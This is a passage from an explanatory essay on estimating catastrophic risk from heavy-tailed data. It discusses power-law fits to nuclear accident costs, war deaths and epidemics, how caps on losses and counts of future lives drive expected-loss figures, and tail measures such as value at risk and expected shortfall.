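times a year. Cirillo and Taleb's fit to wars illustrates the calculation. For conflicts that killed more than 25,000 people, they estimated ξ at 1.50 and σ at 90,620. Such a conflict then has a 3.3 per cent chance of killing more than 10 million people and a 0.7 per cent chance of killing more than 100 million. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the deadliest conflict in their record, the Second World War, killed about 73 million. If ξ were at either end of its 95 per cent interval, with σ adjusted to match, the figure would be 0.3 or 1.2 per cent. That range allows for chance variation in the record, but it still assumes that the same formula holds beyond every war that has happened.

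### Nuclear accident costs

Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, analysed 102 accidents from 1957 to 2011. They set the threshold at $20 million because the reporting of cheaper accidents seemed arbitrary, with more than half of those accidents in the United States. The 61 accidents above the threshold gave an α of 0.56, but the estimate was unstable, rising to 0.79 for the 19 most expensive accidents and to 0.73 with a generalized Pareto fit. They used 0.78 for the tail in their final model and concluded that the costs need an infinite-mean model.

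For the 19 largest accidents, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.41 to 1.16, so a finite mean is still possible. Hofert and Wüthrich also fitted a straight line to the exceedance curve on logarithmic axes, which gave 0.64 with a standard error of only 0.008 for the full set. That standard error is too small because it is calculated as if the points on the curve were independent. Each point counts all the accidents at least as large, so neighbouring points share most of their data.

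Their estimates were much more pessimistic than safety engineers' estimates. They put the annual chance of a loss above $10 billion at an average plant at about 3 in 100,000, whereas a probabilistic risk assessment of the Swiss plant Mühleberg had given about 1 in 10 million. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* found a similar gap. The losses predicted by safety analysis almost disappeared above $1 billion, while recorded losses followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 and no visible cut-off. Part of the gap comes from comparing different things. Mühleberg may be safer than the average plant, and many risk assessments cover only internal failures during normal operation, leaving out causes such as tsunamis.

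The costs are uncertain. Hofert and Wüthrich used an early estimate of $28 billion for Fukushima. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gives an expected cost of $170 billion. Using the higher figure would add $2.3 billion to the average cost of Hofert and Wüthrich's 61 accidents but lower their first estimate of α only from 0.564 to 0.555.

Missing accidents are a different problem because they are more likely to be small. In the invented example above, leaving out the losses of 12 and 15 would reduce the estimate of α from 0.64 to 0.42. Poor reporting just above the threshold therefore makes the tail look heavier than it is. In the larger database behind *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, estimates of α are also lower when the threshold is below $20 million. According to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of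 commercial nuclear energy*, the researchers later published their data online and invited the public to suggest improvements.

That study also found that the distribution of costs had changed around 1980, shortly after Three Mile Island. Among accidents costing more than $20 million, the median fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier. For the 59 later accidents, α was about 0.55, and it stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 as the threshold rose from $20 million to $1 billion. The researchers suggest that better safety systems may have prevented moderate accidents but led to occasional extreme ones. They also suggest that operators began reporting more small accidents, which would lower the median even if the danger had not changed. A statistical test gave a 1.5 per cent chance of a difference this large if nothing had changed, but the researchers picked the date after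 looking at the data, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies.

A single exponent may not describe the largest accidents. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the total cost in the database. When α is below 1, the largest loss is roughly 1 − α of the total, so a single Pareto distribution would need an α of about 0.4 to match Fukushima's share. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* proposes that the largest accidents are "dragon kings", a separate class of events in which the damage runs out of control. For radiation releases, the four largest accidents form a cluster well above the line through the smaller ones, and adding a separate class improves the fit (p = 0.04), though four events is a small sample. For costs, the evidence is weaker, with p-values around 0.1. If the theory is right, smaller accidents are a poor guide to the size of the worst ones, and a stable exponent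 at lower thresholds does not show that the largest losses follow the same distribution.

### War deaths

Cirillo and Taleb's record contains 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The deaths include civilians as well as soldiers, and the record also includes some mass killings by dictatorships. Cirillo and Taleb set the threshold at 25,000 deaths, where ξ was 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12, which gives an α of 0.67. The fit passed their tests, but 59 per cent of the conflicts lie above the threshold, a large share for a method meant to describe only the extremes.

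The usual estimate for wars between states implies a tail exponent α of 0.53, somewhat below Cirillo and Taleb's figure, although it counts only battle deaths. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, out of 95 fought between 1823 and 2003. This is the exponent of the probability density, which many physicists and political scientists report and which is one higher than α. Mistaking it for α would wrongly imply that the mean is finite. The reported standard error is too small for a tail exponent of 1.53, which would have a standard error of at least 0.16 even if all 95 wars were above the threshold.

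Both estimates depend on what counts as one war. Historians group a century of campaigns together as the Mongol invasions, and they treat the Hundred Years' War as a single conflict. Cirillo and Taleb considered splitting conflicts that lasted more than 25 years, but asked why the limit should be 25 and not 17. A later version of their work, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), uses the 25-year rule. The rule affects the tail because it would turn a war that killed 40 million people evenly over a century into four wars with 10 million deaths each.

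Population growth also makes losses from different periods hard to compare. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people when the world had about 240 million inhabitants. The same share of the 2015 population would be 390 million, compared with about 230 million for the Second World War. The 13 million figure is also doubtful. It comes from a fall in the number of people recorded by the tax census, which may partly reflect a shortage of tax collectors after the rebellion. Cirillo and Taleb think the figure could be ten times too high.

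Rescaling every conflict in this way raises the exponent ξ only slightly, from 1.50 to 1.59, but it changes the apparent frequency of great wars much more. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths were 93 years apart on average in the raw data and 35 years apart after rescaling. If such wars happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of none in 60 years is 52 per cent with an average gap of 93 years and 18 per cent with a gap of 35.

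*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) uses raw death counts. Rescaling them by world population makes sense for estimating an individual's risk of dying in a war. Using rescaled counts to forecast the number of deaths requires assuming that wars grow in proportion to the world's population, which is doubtful when most wars involve only a few countries.

The standard errors also assume that the wars are independent. Cirillo and Taleb accept that the First World War helped to cause the Second, but argue that the death toll of one did not determine that of the other. They found that the timing of the largest wars of the past 500 years was consistent with random arrival at a constant rate. This is weak evidence of independence, because there are so few very large wars that only a strong pattern would be detectable. If the sizes of wars depend on each other, or if weapons and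 alliances have changed the distribution, the true uncertainty is larger than the standard errors.

A heavy tail makes such changes difficult to detect. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* points out that averages of power-law data can fluctuate for long periods in ways that resemble a trend. A few decades of relative peace are still weak evidence that large wars have become less frequent, although Cirillo, in his part of *Forecasting* (2020), writes that they mean nothing statistically. Sixty years without a war that kills 5 million people is about 1.4 times as likely if the frequency has halved as if it has stayed at one in 93 years. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of a halving at 58 per cent.

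### Epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. Above a threshold of 200,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.62, or an α of 0.62. They took this as further evidence that the mean looks infinite if one ignores the cap on deaths. But only 25 epidemics were above the threshold, and the standard error of ξ was 0.52. The estimate is therefore 1.2 standard errors above 1, so the data are also consistent with a finite mean.

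Corral's reply, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), questions the record. It contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 that began after 2008. Corral names ten missing epidemics in Spain alone that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their results by deleting some events at random and altering the death tolls, but as Corral says, such tests cannot correct a bias in which epidemics historians wrote down. He repeated his own analysis with the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, when the record is more even, and got similar results. This is mildly reassuring, though the later record could be missing the same kinds of epidemics.

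In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled a much larger record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with death counts for only 182. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics. They measured intensity, or deaths per year divided by the world's population, rather than total deaths. Their threshold was one death per million people per year, which 151 epidemics exceeded. They estimated ξ at 1.40, or an α of 0.71, and the estimate held steady when they varied the threshold by a factor of 40.

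Marani and colleagues kept the distribution of intensities fixed but let the number of epidemics per year change, since it had varied ninefold over the period. At the frequency of 2000 to 2019, an epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918 to 1920 would happen about once in 400 years. At the frequency when that influenza struck, it would happen once in 91 years. Their analysis still assumes that diseases as different as plague and influenza, over three and a half centuries, share one distribution of intensities.

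They gave the estimate of 400 years a 95 per cent interval of 332 to 489 years, which is far too narrow to cover the total uncertainty. They calculated it by randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50 per cent, so it covers errors in the historical figures but not chance variation in which epidemics happened. With 151 epidemics, the standard error formula gives a 95 per cent interval for ξ of about 1.02 to 1.78. Across that range, with the scale adjusted to match, the estimate of 400 years could be anywhere from about 200 to 1,500 years.

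In a conference abstract with the same title, Marani and colleagues extrapolated even further. They estimated that pandemics that killed most of the world's population would occur less than 12,000 years apart on average, even if a vaccine became available within a year. Such a pandemic would be nearly 100 times as intense as the worst in their record. No observation can confirm that the power law holds at that intensity, and a disease that killed so many people would change how people behaved long before it ended.

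### A power law or a lognormal

The table gives the main fits. The intervals are 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Where a study does not report a standard error, it is calculated from the formulas above. For the generalized Pareto fits, the interval for ξ is converted into one for α.

| Study | Losses | Threshold | Number above it | α | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
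| Hofert and Wüthrich | Nuclear accident costs | $20 million | 61 | 0.56 | 0.42–0.71 |
| Hofert and Wüthrich | Nuclear accident costs | $150 million | 19 | 0.79 | 0.41–1.16 |
| *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* | Nuclear accident costs after 1980 | $20 million | 59 | 0.55 | 0.41–0.69 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths in conflicts | 25,000 | 331 | 0.67 | 0.57–0.80 |
| *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* | Battle deaths between states | 7,061 | Fewer than 95 | 0.53 | 0.39–0.67 |
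| Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths in epidemics | 200,000 | 25 | 0.62 | 0.38–1.66 |
| Corral | Deaths in the same epidemics | 33,100 | 43 | 0.34 | 0.24–0.45 |
| Corral | Deaths in the same epidemics | 364,000 | 21 | 0.45 | 0.26–0.64 |
| Marani and colleagues | Epidemic intensity | 1 death per million people per year | 151 | 0.71 | 0.56–0.98 |

All the central estimates are below 1, and only two of the intervals extend above it. But the intervals assume that the tail is a power law. Corral's main objection is that a lognormal distribution fits the epidemics equally well. On logarithmic axes, its exceedance curve bends downwards, as if α were slowly rising. When the distribution is very wide, the bend is so slight that a short stretch of the curve looks straight. The difference matters because a lognormal distribution always has a finite mean.

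Corral fitted a lognormal distribution to all 72 epidemics and then simulated records of the same length from it. The simulated records passed the usual checks for a power law. The ratio of their largest loss to their total did not fall to zero within 72 events, although in theory it must as the number of events grows. Their mean excess rose with the threshold much as it did in the real data. Corral adds that if α is below 1, the true mean excess is infinite, so a graph of its estimates cannot confirm the power-law fit.

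He also tested whether a lognormal distribution fitted the data better than a power law. For the 21 largest epidemics, the lognormal did not fit significantly better, so the simpler power law was adequate. For any longer list, the lognormal fitted significantly better. In the simulated records, a power law was adequate for the largest 23 events on average, even though every event came from a lognormal distribution. We would therefore expect a straight line through the top 21 epidemics whether their sizes followed a power law or a lognormal distribution.

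The strongest evidence against the power law is that the estimates of α from the real epidemics rise with the threshold, from 0.34 to 0.45 and eventually above 1, much as the fitted lognormal distribution predicts. However, the last few estimates are based on only a handful of epidemics.

Corral also objects that a positive ξ from the Hill estimator is no evidence of a heavy tail, because the estimator can only give positive values. He is right about the Hill estimator, but the objection is less convincing because the generalized Pareto distribution also allows zero and negative values, and Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of 1.62 is three standard errors above zero. Even so, a wide lognormal distribution can produce a clearly positive estimate at any threshold the record can reach.

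Theory gives some support to the power law. In a simple model of contagion, each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, outbreaks stay small, and if R is above 1, an outbreak may spread without limit. At exactly R = 1, the total number of infections has a power-law tail with α = 1/2. Corral suggests that people may push real epidemics towards that point, because they take precautions when deaths mount and relax when they fall. He calls this scenario highly idealised, and the exponent changes if a few people infect very many others. The model makes a heavy tail plausible but does not determine the exponent for real epidemics or how far the power law extends.

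The expected loss depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Corral asked how many deaths to expect from an epidemic that had already killed a million people. The 18 epidemics of that size on record killed 21 million people on average. The lognormal distribution gives an expected toll of 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gives an infinite one. Corral thought even 109 million seemed too large, and he offered the calculation only as a mathematical exercise. Still, it shows that rejecting the power law doesn't make the danger small, because the lognormal distribution makes the most extreme epidemics rarer but still has a mean five times the recorded average.

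## How the assumed maximum loss drives the estimate

If deaths are capped, even the heavy-tailed distributions fitted to wars and epidemics have a finite mean. That mean depends on the size of the cap and on how the analyst treats losses close to it, and the historical record is little help with either.

### What a cap does to the mean

Suppose that the death tolls of events killing at least 1,000 people follow a Pareto distribution, and that an analyst counts any toll above 8 billion as 8 billion. If θ is the smallest toll and H is the cap, the area under the exceedance curve up to H gives

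mean = θ + θ × [(H/θ)^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α)

or θ × [1 + ln(H/θ)] when α is exactly 1. Here H/θ is 8 million. With α = 0.7, 8,000,000^0.3 is 117.7, so the mean is 1,000 + 1,000 × 116.7 / 0.3, or about 390,000 deaths per event.

| Cap on deaths | Mean, α = 0.7 | Mean, α = 1 | Mean, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 96,000 | 12,300 | 2,993 |
| 800 million | 194,000 | 14,600 | 2,998 |
| 8 billion | 390,000 | 16,900 | 2,999 |
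| None | Infinite | Infinite | 3,000 |

The cap hardly matters when α = 1.5, but when α = 0.7, lowering it tenfold roughly halves the mean, because 10^0.3 is about 2. About two-thirds of the 390,000 comes from events that kill more than 800 million people. The formula implies that one event in 13,600 is this large, though no event in history has been.

The exponent α affects the mean even more than the cap does. With the cap at 8 billion, the mean is 1.4 million for α = 0.6 and 116,000 for α = 0.8, a factor of 12. Cirillo and Taleb's 95 per cent interval for wars, 0.57 to 0.80, is slightly wider than the range from 0.6 to 0.8, so the mean is uncertain by more than a factor of 12 even though the cap makes it finite.

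The analyst also has to decide how to treat the probability that the formula gives to losses above the cap. Counting each of those losses as 8 billion deaths assumes that one event in 68,000 kills everyone. Ruling them out and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1 lowers the mean from 390,000 deaths to 272,000.

Insurers can sometimes see a cap in their data. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) explains that policy limits or the value of a building can cut off the largest claims. On a graph where Pareto losses form a straight line, the top few points then bend away from it. Insurers can also run a statistical test, in which they assume there is no cap and reject that assumption if the largest claims fit it badly. The test can work for insurance because some claims come close to the limit. No war or epidemic has killed anywhere near 8 billion people, so the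 record cannot show how the tail ends.

### The shadow mean

Cirillo and Taleb wanted to use extreme value theory on wars and epidemics without accepting an infinite mean. Their method stretches the scale of losses so that the cap moves to infinity. If y is the real loss, L the smallest loss and H the cap, the stretched loss is

z = L − H × ln[(H − y) / (H − L)]

With H at 8 billion, a toll of 100 million becomes 100.6 million, so the formula barely changes the toll of any event on record. A toll of 4 billion becomes 5.5 billion, 7.92 billion becomes 37 billion, and 8 billion becomes infinite. The method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched losses, which have no upper limit, then converts the fitted distribution back to real losses. The mean of the converted distribution is called the "shadow mean" because it isn't directly visible in the data.

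Cirillo and Taleb scaled past war tolls up to the modern population and, for wars above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, found a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths, against a recorded average of 17.7 million. The ratio of the shadow mean to the recorded average ranged from 1.85 to 2.88 as they varied the threshold. A later version in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* puts the shadow mean at three or more times the recorded average. For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, they found a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, against a recorded average of 13.9 million.

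Raising the cap on war deaths from 7.2 to 9 billion increased the shadow mean only from 36.9 to 40.4 million, and the researchers concluded that the cap's exact value was unimportant. This is true if the cap is the world's population, which demographers know fairly accurately. But if something else limited deaths to a tenth of the population, the shadow mean would fall by more than half.

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, defend the method as smoother than a hard cut-off, which produces a "cliff" where the probability drops to zero. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, replies that the method isn't smooth. It takes the probability that a power law would place above the cap and moves it to just below the cap. With α = 0.62, the method implies that about one in 1,200 epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people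 would kill over 90 per cent of humanity. With a hard cut-off, the figure is about one in 11,000. Corral calls the method's result "unphysical", since there is no reason to think that epidemics that kill nearly everyone are so likely.

He then compared several ways of ending the tail. All the means below are for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths and use almost the same α. In the exponential versions, the power law fades out gradually around the stated scale.

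| How the tail ends | Mean deaths (millions) |
|---|---|
| Exponential, scale 80 million | 2.7 |
| Exponential, scale 800 million | 6.6 |
| Exponential, scale 8 billion | 16.3 |
| Hard cut-off at 8 billion | 18.3 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's method | 26.5 |
| Larger tolls counted as 8 billion | 29.9 |
| Average of the record | 14.0 |

In Corral's figures, a hard cut-off gives a lower mean than Taleb and Cirillo's method for the same α. Taleb and Cirillo claimed it would give a higher one.

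Corral also thinks the world's population is a poor guide to the maximum. In the simple contagion model with R = 1, the size of the largest outbreaks grows with the square of the number of generations of infection, while the number of people who could be infected grows exponentially. The disease therefore reaches only a tiny part of the population. If real epidemics behave similarly, the estimates in the lower rows of the table are too high. Nobody knows how closely they do, because the record lacks the necessary information on where people died.

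The models agree closely up to about a billion deaths, except for the exponential ones, which diverge at somewhat lower tolls. A record of 72 epidemics has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one that killed more than a billion people. Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless and that analysts should use other measures of risk.

I think this goes a little too far. The lowest figure in the table is hard to reconcile with the record, because under that model a list of 25 large epidemics would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including one as deadly as the Black Death. Without that figure, the means range from 6.6 to 29.9 million, which is wide but still useful for someone deciding whether to spend millions or billions on prevention. But the range leaves out the uncertainty about α, and reporting a single shadow mean to three digits hides both that uncertainty and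 the range itself.

### Worst cases for reactors

A reactor accident has no obvious maximum loss, such as the world's population, so engineers have to build one from assumptions. In 1957, Congress was about to limit the nuclear industry's liability and asked how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in a report called WASH-740. The worst of its three cases assumed that half the radioactive material in a 500-megawatt (thermal) reactor escaped in unfavourable weather, with no containment building to stop it. The report estimated that this would kill up to 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage.

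According to a history of the period reprinted by the NRC, the scientists guessed that a major accident had a probability of between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor-year. Multiplying by 3,400 deaths gives between 0.0000034 and 0.034 expected deaths per reactor-year. The public mostly remembered the 3,400. Time magazine thought the example had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any critic's argument.

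The 1964–65 revision was supposed to be more reassuring, since engineers had learned a good deal about safety in the meantime. But the Brookhaven team declined to estimate probabilities and gave no credit for safety equipment. Its leader, Kenneth Downes, defined the worst accident as the most pessimistic one "that cannot be shown false". Under that rule, the estimated death toll rose with reactor size, and better safety systems could not reduce it. WASH-740 had assumed a plant that produced 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, while Oyster Creek, then under construction, was designed to produce 515. *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, on the Environment & Society Portal, gives the new worst case as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage. Wellock attributes the increase simply to the larger plants.

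The worst accident in Rasmussen's study, ten years later, would have caused 3,300 early deaths, almost the same as in WASH-740, but his team also estimated its probability. In 1982, Sandia National Laboratories published a siting study, usually called CRAC-II after its computer program. It assumed releases of several sizes and calculated the harm each would cause at different American sites. For the largest release at Indian Point, near New York City, the worst results were around 50,000 deaths and about $300 billion of damage. The study tested how the harm varies with the release and the site, and did not calculate how likely such a release was at Indian Point, although people often quote these figures as the risk of the plant.

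The NRC's State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, published in 2012, reanalysed the Surry and Peach Bottom plants using better models of how a core melts. The predicted releases were smaller and slower than in the older studies. A draft estimated that 1 to 2 per cent of the core's caesium-137 would escape, where earlier work had assumed up to 60 per cent. People would have more time to leave, and the analysts found essentially no risk of early death from radiation.

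This improvement is partly real, since the new models drew on decades of experiments. But the analysts also left out most accident sequences with a calculated frequency below about one in a million per reactor-year, or one in 10 million for those that bypass the containment, so the results cannot show how bad the rarest sequences would be. If one of these could kill 50,000 people once in 10 million reactor-years, it would add 0.005 expected deaths a year for each reactor, about a hundred times the figure implied by Rasmussen's curve for early deaths.

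### The reasonable worst case

Governments face the same choice when they plan for emergencies. Britain's National Risk Register describes most hazards by a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible after officials exclude the highly unlikely ones. This method is sensible for emergency planning, because hospitals and councils need a definite number of casualties to prepare for, and preparing for every conceivable disaster would cost far too much.

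Ignoring highly unlikely events is much less suitable for estimating expected loss, because for some hazards those events account for most of it. For the events from the start of this section, with α = 0.7 and a cap of 8 billion deaths, ignoring the worst one in 1,000 excludes every event that kills more than 19 million people. Those events account for 89 per cent of the expected deaths. With α = 1.5, the same rule excludes only 10 per cent.

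The 2017 register shows how a plausible limit can be too low. Its pandemic influenza scenario involved up to 750,000 British deaths, but its scenario for a new infectious disease involved at most 100. Covid-19, a new disease rather than influenza, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. In 2024, the public inquiry into the pandemic criticised the government for relying on a single scenario for each kind of risk and recommended considering a wider range.

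The scoring also hides differences between large losses. The 2023 register puts any event with more than 1,000 deaths in its top band for fatalities, so an accident that kills 1,100 people gets the same fatality score as the register's pandemic scenario, with up to 840,000 deaths. Multiplying that score by likelihood would make the two look equally bad if they were equally likely.

Calculating an expected loss requires a probability curve that covers losses of every size. *Pandemic risk*, an economic study of influenza, uses a curve with no upper limit. It calibrates the curve with past pandemics and classifies the 1918 pandemic as severe. Worse pandemics can still add to the expected loss, but how much depends on the shape of the curve beyond the data.

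### Counting people who would have been born

All these caps count deaths among people alive when the disaster happens. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this misses most of what is at stake in human extinction. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the Earth could remain habitable for at least a billion years and the survivors might rebuild. He thought most people would rank the two differences the other way round.

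In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom calculated that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. His figure rose to 10⁵² lives if humanity's descendants settled other stars and ran minds on computers. Jason Matheny assumed a much shorter future in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), with 10 billion people surviving for 1.6 million years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. He calculated that if a $20 billion asteroid defence halved a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century, it would save 8 billion years of life on average, at $2.50 each.

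Counting future lives makes the assumed maximum loss important even when the tail is thin. Suppose that an event that kills everyone counts as a loss of 10¹⁶ lives instead of 8 billion. With α = 0.7, one event in 68,000 reaches the cap, and such events now add 147 billion lives to the mean, which was 390,000 before. With α = 1.5, only one event in 23 billion reaches the cap, but the mean still rises from 3,000 to about 445,000. If the analyst uses a hard cut-off that rules out extinction, the future lives add nothing. The choice of whether to use this cut-off changed the earlier mean by less than a third, but with α = 0.7 it now changes the mean by a factor of more than 500,000.

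The probability of the assumed maximum loss is entirely extrapolated, so no record of past disasters can establish it. Killing the last few thousand people, on remote islands or in submarines, may be far harder than a power law implies. But a disaster that killed most people might also leave too few survivors for the population to recover.

Many philosophers reject counting people who are never born as losses. Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality requires us to make people happy, not to make more happy people. On his view, someone who is never born loses nothing, so extinction is bad for the people who die and for those whose projects it ends, but not for the unborn. The difference between Parfit's two wars is then about 80 million deaths, which is terrible but much smaller than the loss of the first 99 per cent. Counting every possible life also seems to make any decision not to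 have children a serious harm, which few people believe.

Parfit objected to the simplest form of this view. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born. If a country uses up its resources and leaves its descendants poor, those particular descendants would not have existed under another policy, so it has made none of them worse off. Under a rule that counts only harm to particular people, the country would have done nothing wrong. This is a good reason to care how future people live, but it doesn't show that failing to create them is a loss.

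Another objection is that distant lives should not count equally. If a life's weight falls by 1 per cent for each year into the future, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives count as only about a billion. But one death today then counts as much as 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, and it is hard to see why the date alone should matter so much.

David Thorstad accepts equal weight for future lives in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) but questions the length of the future. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect four more centuries on average. Halving the risk in this century alone raises the average to 4.5, a gain of only half a century. The gain is the same at a constant risk of 1 per cent, where the average rises from 99 to 99.5. Figures like Matheny's therefore require the risk to be very low in later centuries. Someone who expects the risk to stay high cannot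 consistently include a billion years of future lives in the estimate.

These disagreements make a combined total hard to interpret. If the total includes 10¹⁶ future lives, almost all of it comes from multiplying the probability of extinction by a number that depends on a moral assumption about how to count those lives. Reporting expected deaths among living people separately from the estimated probability of extinction lets readers with different views use both numbers.

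## Measures of tail risk: value at risk, expected shortfall and their limits

Banks and insurers usually supplement the mean with measures of the tail, which describe how bad a very bad year would be. Some of these measures still work when the mean is infinite or depends on a guessed cap, but expected shortfall, which many risk specialists prefer, does not work in those cases.

### Three measures and their users

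Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a year's losses will exceed with only a stated small probability. For a loss X and a level p, such as 99 per cent,

VaR_p(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ p

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst cases, so at the 99 per cent level it covers the worst 1 per cent. The formula averages VaR over all the levels above p:

ES_p(X) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from p to 1

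In the hurricane example from the first section, a category 5 storm costs 15 million and has an annual probability of 0.3 per cent, category 4 costs 8 million (0.6 per cent) and category 3 costs 5 million (1.1 per cent). The chance of losing more than 5 million is 0.9 per cent, so the 99 per cent VaR is 5 million. The worst 1 per cent of years consists of all the category 5 and category 4 years, plus enough category 3 years to make up the last 0.1 per cent. The ES is therefore (0.003 × 15 + 0.006 × 8 + 0.001 × 5) / 0.01 = 9.8 million.

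VaR does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. If a category 5 storm cost 1.5 billion instead of 15 million, the VaR would still be 5 million, but the ES would rise to 455 million.

Chen and Wang call VaR and ES the two regulatory risk measures in insurance and finance. The European Union's Solvency II rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a one-year VaR at 99.5 per cent, or a 1-in-200-year loss. Switzerland uses ES at 99 per cent for its insurers. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has replaced VaR with ES at 97.5 per cent in its rules for trading losses.

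Property insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) often use a third measure, probable maximum loss, which isn't a maximum despite its name. In catastrophe insurance it usually means the loss with a stated return period, such as 100 or 250 years, which makes it a VaR. Someone insuring a single factory may instead use it to mean the loss from the worst fire expected if the sprinklers work.

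### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Stated for losses, they are:

- If Y is at least as large as X in every possible case, then Y is at least as risky.
- Adding a certain loss of €1 million adds €1 million to the risk.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
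- The risk of X and Y together is no greater than the risk of X plus the risk of Y.

Expected shortfall (ES) has all four properties of a coherent risk measure, but value at risk (VaR) can fail one of them, subadditivity, which requires that the measured risk of a combination be no greater than the sum of the risks of its parts. Suppose two chemical plants each have an independent 0.8 per cent chance of a $1 billion accident in a year. Each plant's 99 per cent VaR is zero, because the chance of an accident is below 1 per cent. The chance of at least one accident is 1.6 per cent, so the VaR of the two plants together is $1 billion. If a regulator required companies to hold capital equal to their VaR, an owner of both plants could avoid the requirement by putting each in a separate company. The 99 per cent ES is $0.8 billion for each plant and about $1.01 billion for both together, so if the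 requirement were based on ES, separating the plants would not reduce the total capital required.

Subadditivity is also convenient because a bank can add up the ES of its departments and know that the ES of the whole bank is no higher than that sum. But some researchers doubt that every measure should be subadditive, because when two companies merge, a loss that would have bankrupted only one of them can bankrupt the combined company. This is a good argument against assuming that larger companies are always safer, but it doesn't justify a measure that gives both chemical plants a risk of zero.

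### Computing expected shortfall

In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev gave a way to find VaR and ES together. ("Conditional value at risk" is another name for ES.) For any amount c, calculate

F(c) = c + E[the part of X above c] / (1 − p)

The lowest value of F is the ES, and the c that produces it is the VaR. If c is a reserve, raising it by one euro costs a euro but saves 1/(1 − p) euros whenever the loss exceeds c, so the average saving is P(X > c)/(1 − p). Raising c therefore lowers F until P(X > c) falls to 1 − p, which happens at the VaR.

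For the hurricanes, F is 11.8 million at c = 3 million, 9.8 million at c = 5 million and 10.1 million at c = 8 million. The minimum is at c = 5 million, which agrees with the direct calculation.

The formula is most useful for choosing among many portfolios. A computer can vary the portfolio and c at the same time, and given a list of scenarios, the problem becomes a linear programme, which computers solve quickly even when it is very large. A portfolio with a low ES also has a low VaR, because ES is never below VaR.

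In a list of scenarios, one scenario can straddle the 99 per cent line, as category 3 does. Averaging only the losses above 5 million gives 10.3 million, and averaging all losses of at least 5 million gives 7.4 million. Neither average is the ES, and such simple averages are not coherent in general. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the method to these cases and showed that ES, properly defined, remains coherent.

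### The partitioned method

Engineers arrived at a similar idea separately. Asbeck and Haimes published the partitioned multiobjective risk method in 1984, and Haimes later built on it to address the faults he saw in the mean. *Generalized Quantification of Risk Associated with Extreme Events* (Mitsiopoulos and Haimes, 1989) explains that the method typically divides the probability axis into three ranges and averages the loss within each: frequent small losses, intermediate losses and rare large ones. The average for the rare large losses is written f₄.

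With dividing lines at 90 and 99 per cent, the hurricane losses average zero in the best 90 per cent of years, 2 million in the next 9 per cent and 9.8 million in the worst 1 per cent. Weighted by 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, these averages add up to the ordinary mean of 278,000.

Suppose the insurer can pay either for roof repairs that prevent all category 1 damage or for a sea wall that limits category 5 damage to 5 million. The repairs reduce the mean annual loss by 40,000, while the wall reduces it by only 30,000. But the wall also lowers f₄ from 9.8 to 6.8 million, and the repairs don't change it. The decision-maker has to weigh these effects against each other because, as *Multiobjective risk-impact analysis method* explains, the method is meant to avoid putting catastrophes and frequent minor harm on a common scale.

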